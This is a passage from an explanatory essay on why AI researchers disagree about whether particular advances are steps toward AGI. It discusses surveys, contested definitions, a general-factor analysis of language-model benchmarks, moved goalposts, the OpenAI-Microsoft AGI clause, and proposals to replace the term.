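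The results also become outdated quickly. Michael and colleagues asked their question before ChatGPT was released, and the last AI Impacts figures above predate the first reasoning models. AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so its respondents could have known about o1 and perhaps o3, but not about the Olympiad results of July 2025 or anything from 2026. The 76 percent figure is therefore not evidence of the field's opinion of Astra.

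### A majority for a broad line of work

None of these surveys included a question about a specific advance, so none shows that researchers widely accept one as a step toward AGI. Müller and Bostrom offered "neural networks" as a choice, which covers everything from LeNet to Astra. Statement 3-2 covered recent large-scale modeling, so respondents could agree with it while thinking of different systems, such as GPT-3 or game-playing agents. The AI Impacts surveys recorded changes in forecast dates but did not connect them to a particular system.

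Only a narrow majority, 57 percent, agreed even about the broad line of work, and the survey could not show which of them had once been doubters. The same statement would probably get more support today, given how far forecasts moved after 2022, but that is a guess. A better survey would have separate questions about the transformer, training on human preferences and reasoning models. Respondents would say whether each is likely to be part of AGI and whether it changed their forecast, and the same people would answer again a few years later.

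## Why researchers still disagree

Researchers disagree about whether any of these systems was a step toward AGI, even though they can run many of the same models and read the same test results. Missing evidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. People have blamed definitions of AGI, the nature of intelligence, shifting standards, money, and the difficulty of judging an unfinished technology. These explanations are compatible, but some fit the record better than others.

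### One phrase, two verdicts

The most common explanation is that people define AGI differently. Aguilera Briones gives the example of the phrase "well-educated adult", which two people can use and still draw opposite conclusions from the same scores. Someone who claims that AGI has arrived may mean that a model beats such a person at many separate tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared machines with a well-educated adult, but they required a match across ten abilities, so a model without lasting memory does not qualify, no matter how many exams it passes.

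Aguilera Briones doubts that more test results will end such disputes. He relies on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested concept", a term that both describes something and judges its worth. Calling an object "art", for example, usually implies that it has value, so people who value different things will keep disagreeing about whether it is art, however closely they study it. "Intelligence" is similar. Gallie also required people on each side to recognize a shared example of the concept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. Humans are the obvious candidate, but some researchers deny that humans have general intelligence.

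Researchers can accept the same definition of AGI and still disagree. Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio both signed the definition by which GPT-5 scored 57 percent, although GPT-4 had transformed Bengio's forecast and barely changed Marcus's opinion of language models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, concludes that definitions account for much of the disagreement about forecasts but not all of it. It says that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed and checked the work. Some of the remaining disagreement is about unresolved factual questions, such as whether today's methods can give a model lasting memory.

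### Is there a single quantity to measure?

Psychologists gave "general intelligence" a technical meaning long before AI researchers adopted the phrase, and it doesn't refer to how many things one mind can do. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, g, lay behind all the scores. Psychologists can estimate g by finding the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, this total captures

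share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. Five unrelated tests give 20 percent, and five that all correlate at 0.5 give 60 percent. For human tests, the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same calculation for language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five core tests. The general factor captured 90 percent of the variation. Part of this came from newer models being better at everything, but 77 percent remained after he removed the trend over time. The table gives the correlations for four of the ten pairs of tests.

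| Pair of tests | After removing the trend over time | After removing the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic and programming | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Competition mathematics and graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| General knowledge and programming | 0.76 to 0.79 | −0.40 |
| School arithmetic and graduate-level science | 0.47 | −0.80 |

All ten correlations in the first column's analysis were positive. A model that does well for its date on one of these exams usually does well on the others, which is some evidence that there is a single quantity to argue about.

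Krakauer interprets the negative numbers in the last column as trade-offs beneath the general factor, such as programming getting worse as knowledge improves. But most of them can be explained by arithmetic. The general factor here is close to a plain average of the five scores, and a model's deviations from its own average must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, and deviations of similar size on each, this alone produces a mean correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The useful information is which tests vary together, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

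The "fall" in his title is the drop in the share of variation in scores captured by the general factor, from 92 percent among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77 percent among seven from the following six months. Krakauer thinks companies first relied on larger models and more data, then began to specialize. The drop could also come from the tests, because average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent, and scores near the top of an exam leave less variation to correlate. On a smaller set of four tests, the figure fell to 64 percent once reasoning models appeared, but that result rests on only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm a second factor.

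He concludes that AI is not developing toward AGI in the psychologists' sense. But that sense concerns whether abilities vary together across a population of models, while nearly everyone who argues about AGI is asking what one machine can do. A population of models could have a very strong general factor even if every model in it were weak. The factor may also lack a single cause, since language models learn from overlapping web text, which could raise all their scores together.

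If machine ability has several dimensions, an advance could raise scores greatly on one test and not at all on another, and people who trust different tests would disagree about it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored about eight times as high as the previous model on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but the same on a broad index of other tests. Krakauer's five tests are all written exams with checkable answers, and none requires long-term memory or handling physical objects. A single number may summarize exam performance well and still miss the abilities that critics say machines lack.

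### Moved goalposts and broken tests

Enthusiasts often say that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in her history of AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike or even superhuman.

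The ELIZA effect is the opposite error, seeing a mind behind text that a simple program produced. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the ELIZA chatbot in the 1960s, was alarmed that people confided in it even when they knew it was a program. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that many users avoided questions that would confuse it, to keep up the illusion. Douglas Hofstadter warned against the ELIZA effect, but he also argued that people redraw the boundary of "real intelligence" to keep humans special.

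Both effects can produce the same history, in which a system impresses people who later think less of it. They may have undervalued it once they understood it, or overvalued it at first. To find out which, someone has to test the system in a way that doesn't depend on impressions. Horace He gave GPT-4 old and new programming problems, and it solved only the old ones, which showed that the first reports had overrated it. The addition problems given to GPT-3 showed the reverse, that it could do more than repeat its training text.

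The AI effect can't explain the whole dispute, because some researchers have changed their views after AI successes. Forecasts from the researchers that AI Impacts surveyed barely changed between 2016 and 2022, but in the following year their forecast for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer. François Chollet also changed his opinion of language models because of o3.

Aguilera Briones suggests that to revise a standard honestly, people should fix the threshold in advance, record any change, keep older results interpretable and apply the new version only to future results. Chollet's foundation did fairly well by these rules when it replaced the first ARC puzzles with harder ones. It published its reasons and numbered the versions, although scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

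The last rule suits a contract or a prize better than a scientific question. Under it, someone who said before 1997 that chess required general intelligence would have to keep calling Deep Blue intelligent, even after learning that chess was a bad test. Often nobody can see a test's weakness until a machine exploits it. A change of standard is therefore more credible if there is evidence against the test that doesn't depend on disliking the machine that passed it. There is such evidence against the Turing test, because ELIZA did about as well on it as GPT-4o, and against chess, because Deep Blue couldn't play checkers.

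The age of a requirement also helps show whether it is a moved goalpost. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He now says they can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Learning from experience is an old requirement, which a 1994 statement on intelligence signed by 52 psychologists already included. Requiring breakthroughs looks much more like a moved goalpost, since most people never produce a scientific breakthrough either.

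### Money, careers and a contract

Some people suspect that financial interests influence claims about AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an unusually direct interest of this kind. For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to enforce, and the two companies repeatedly revised the terms.

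| Terms | How they would establish AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | Microsoft would lose rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profit | the same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and independent experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and the sharing of revenue would end |
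| April 2026 | not mentioned in the announcement | payments continue through 2030 whatever happens |

According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare AGI until the 2025 agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that this agreement gave Microsoft rights through 2032 to models developed after AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license would no longer be exclusive and that payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies haven't explained the change or said whether the expert panel still has a role.

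Under the early terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, but their public statements didn't follow those incentives. Microsoft's researchers called GPT-4 an early but "incomplete" version of AGI in 2023. OpenAI's president said "I do think we're there" only in September 2026, five months after the announcement that apparently ended the clause. The incentives may still have mattered, since the $100 billion condition could have made an earlier declaration pointless, and an "incomplete" AGI would not have triggered the clause.

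The companies also have other, conflicting interests. A company raising money benefits if investors think AGI is near or already here, while one trying to avoid regulation benefits if officials think it is far away. Aguilera Briones notes that definitions based on economic value can serve both purposes, so a firm can use the same definition with investors and officials. Pointing to these interests doesn't explain much, because someone can find a motive for almost any statement after the fact.

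Critics also have a stake in the answer. LeCun, whose company is based on world models, co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends replacing AGI with a goal that, in its account, points toward world models. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and he would be vindicated if language models stalled.

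A claim deserves less weight when the speaker has an interest in people believing it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a chip seller would announce AGI if it had arrived, and a 60 percent chance if it hadn't (both figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, the announcement multiplies the odds that AGI has arrived by only about 1.3. A statement that seems to go against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory that builds Gemini, yet Fortune (2026) reports that he told a Davos audience that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

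People can check an argument without trusting the person who made it, so the fact that LeCun has a company doesn't affect how strong his arguments are. His argument about physical understanding is better than his formula for accumulating errors, which fails for reasoning models because they can recover from mistakes.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers may also agree that the field has advanced but disagree about which advance deserves the credit. AlexNet combined a network design and a training procedure from the 1980s with a large set of labeled photographs and graphics cards made for video games, and its error rate was 10.9 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. If, to simplify, the network, the photographs and the cards were each indispensable to that lead, removing any one would have erased it, so each would seem to deserve credit for all 10.9 points. The credit would then total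 32.7 points, three times the actual lead.

Experiments can sometimes show how much one idea contributed to a single program. DeepMind found that its Atari agent scored lower without experience replay, and it measured how much weaker AlphaGo Zero was without its tree search. But no experiment can show how AI research would have gone in the 2010s without graphics cards. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning won what she calls a hardware lottery, because the chips that became widely available happened to suit it. If she is right, people credit ideas for some progress that was due to chips developed for video games.

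If the problem of credit were an important cause of disagreement, researchers would agree more readily about broad lines of work than about particular systems. That matches what Marcus and LeCun have said. Both accept deep learning as a likely component of AGI, but neither accepts GPT-4 as a major step toward it. The surveys didn't ask about particular systems, so it is hard to check whether other researchers follow the same pattern. The problem of credit can't explain why people disagree about whether an entire line of work, such as language models, leads to AGI.

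### What nobody can know yet

Researchers have no AGI to examine, so they can judge its likely components only by which advances later systems keep using. The transformer does well by this standard because GPT-3, Gato and ChatGPT were all built on it.

But an industry can keep using a method for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Transformers suit the chips companies already own, so engineers have a reason to prefer them to a design that might work better on different hardware. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that the industry once committed itself to expert systems while deep learning was neglected for decades. Someone judging by adoption in the mid-1980s would therefore have picked the wrong component.

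A good theory of general intelligence could settle whether an advance is a step toward AGI before anyone builds one. Engineers can predict whether a wing design will produce enough lift before the airplane is built, because they have a theory of lift. Legg and Hutter's formula defines a goal for intelligent machines, but it doesn't specify which parts a practical one must have. Even a working AGI would show only that its own parts were sufficient, since an AGI built differently might not need all of them.

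This explains especially well why better results haven't brought agreement about components. LeCun could accept that language models solve Olympiad problems and still expect AGI to need a different design. This explanation doesn't account for disagreements about closeness to AGI, which people could reduce now by agreeing on a scale.

### Proposals to drop the term

Some researchers think the question itself is a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general, so a machine that matches it wouldn't be either. They say people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. They deny that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is objectively good at chess, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better, and they conclude that people are bad at the game.

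They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. A system with finite resources that tried to cover infinitely many tasks would have almost no resources for each. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it mainly by how quickly it learns new tasks.

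Hassabis had already answered LeCun on this point in December 2025. The Decoder quotes him as saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any practical, finite system, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with him. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

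The no-free-lunch theorem is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because it counts all problems equally and most of them are useless. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, whereas the real world has a great deal of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves restrict SAI to important tasks, and someone has to decide which tasks those are. Their best point is the practical one that a goal of imitating people leaves out useful things people can't do.

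Changing the name from AGI to SAI wouldn't end the argument. If researchers asked whether GPT-6 Astra is a step toward SAI, they would probably divide much as they do now. LeCun would say that SAI requires world models, and others would point to how quickly Astra learned unfamiliar games.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different objection, that talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus because people who use the same word assume they share a goal. They also argue that it encourages bad science, since vague claims are hard to refute, and hides choices about values behind technical language. They recommend replacing the single goal with several specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. The 2022 survey of language researchers illustrates the first problem, because it reported 57 percent agreement about steps toward AGI but deliberately left the term undefined.

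These are good reasons not to organize a field around AGI, but they don't show that machines aren't approaching it. Sarma and colleagues also think the concept can be useful without consensus. They think governments should treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for, just as military planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability.

The advice to be specific would help most with disputes about facts. Researchers can test whether a model retains on Friday what a user taught it on Monday, or whether a robot can clear a table in a house it has never entered. People who disagree about AGI could still agree on the results.
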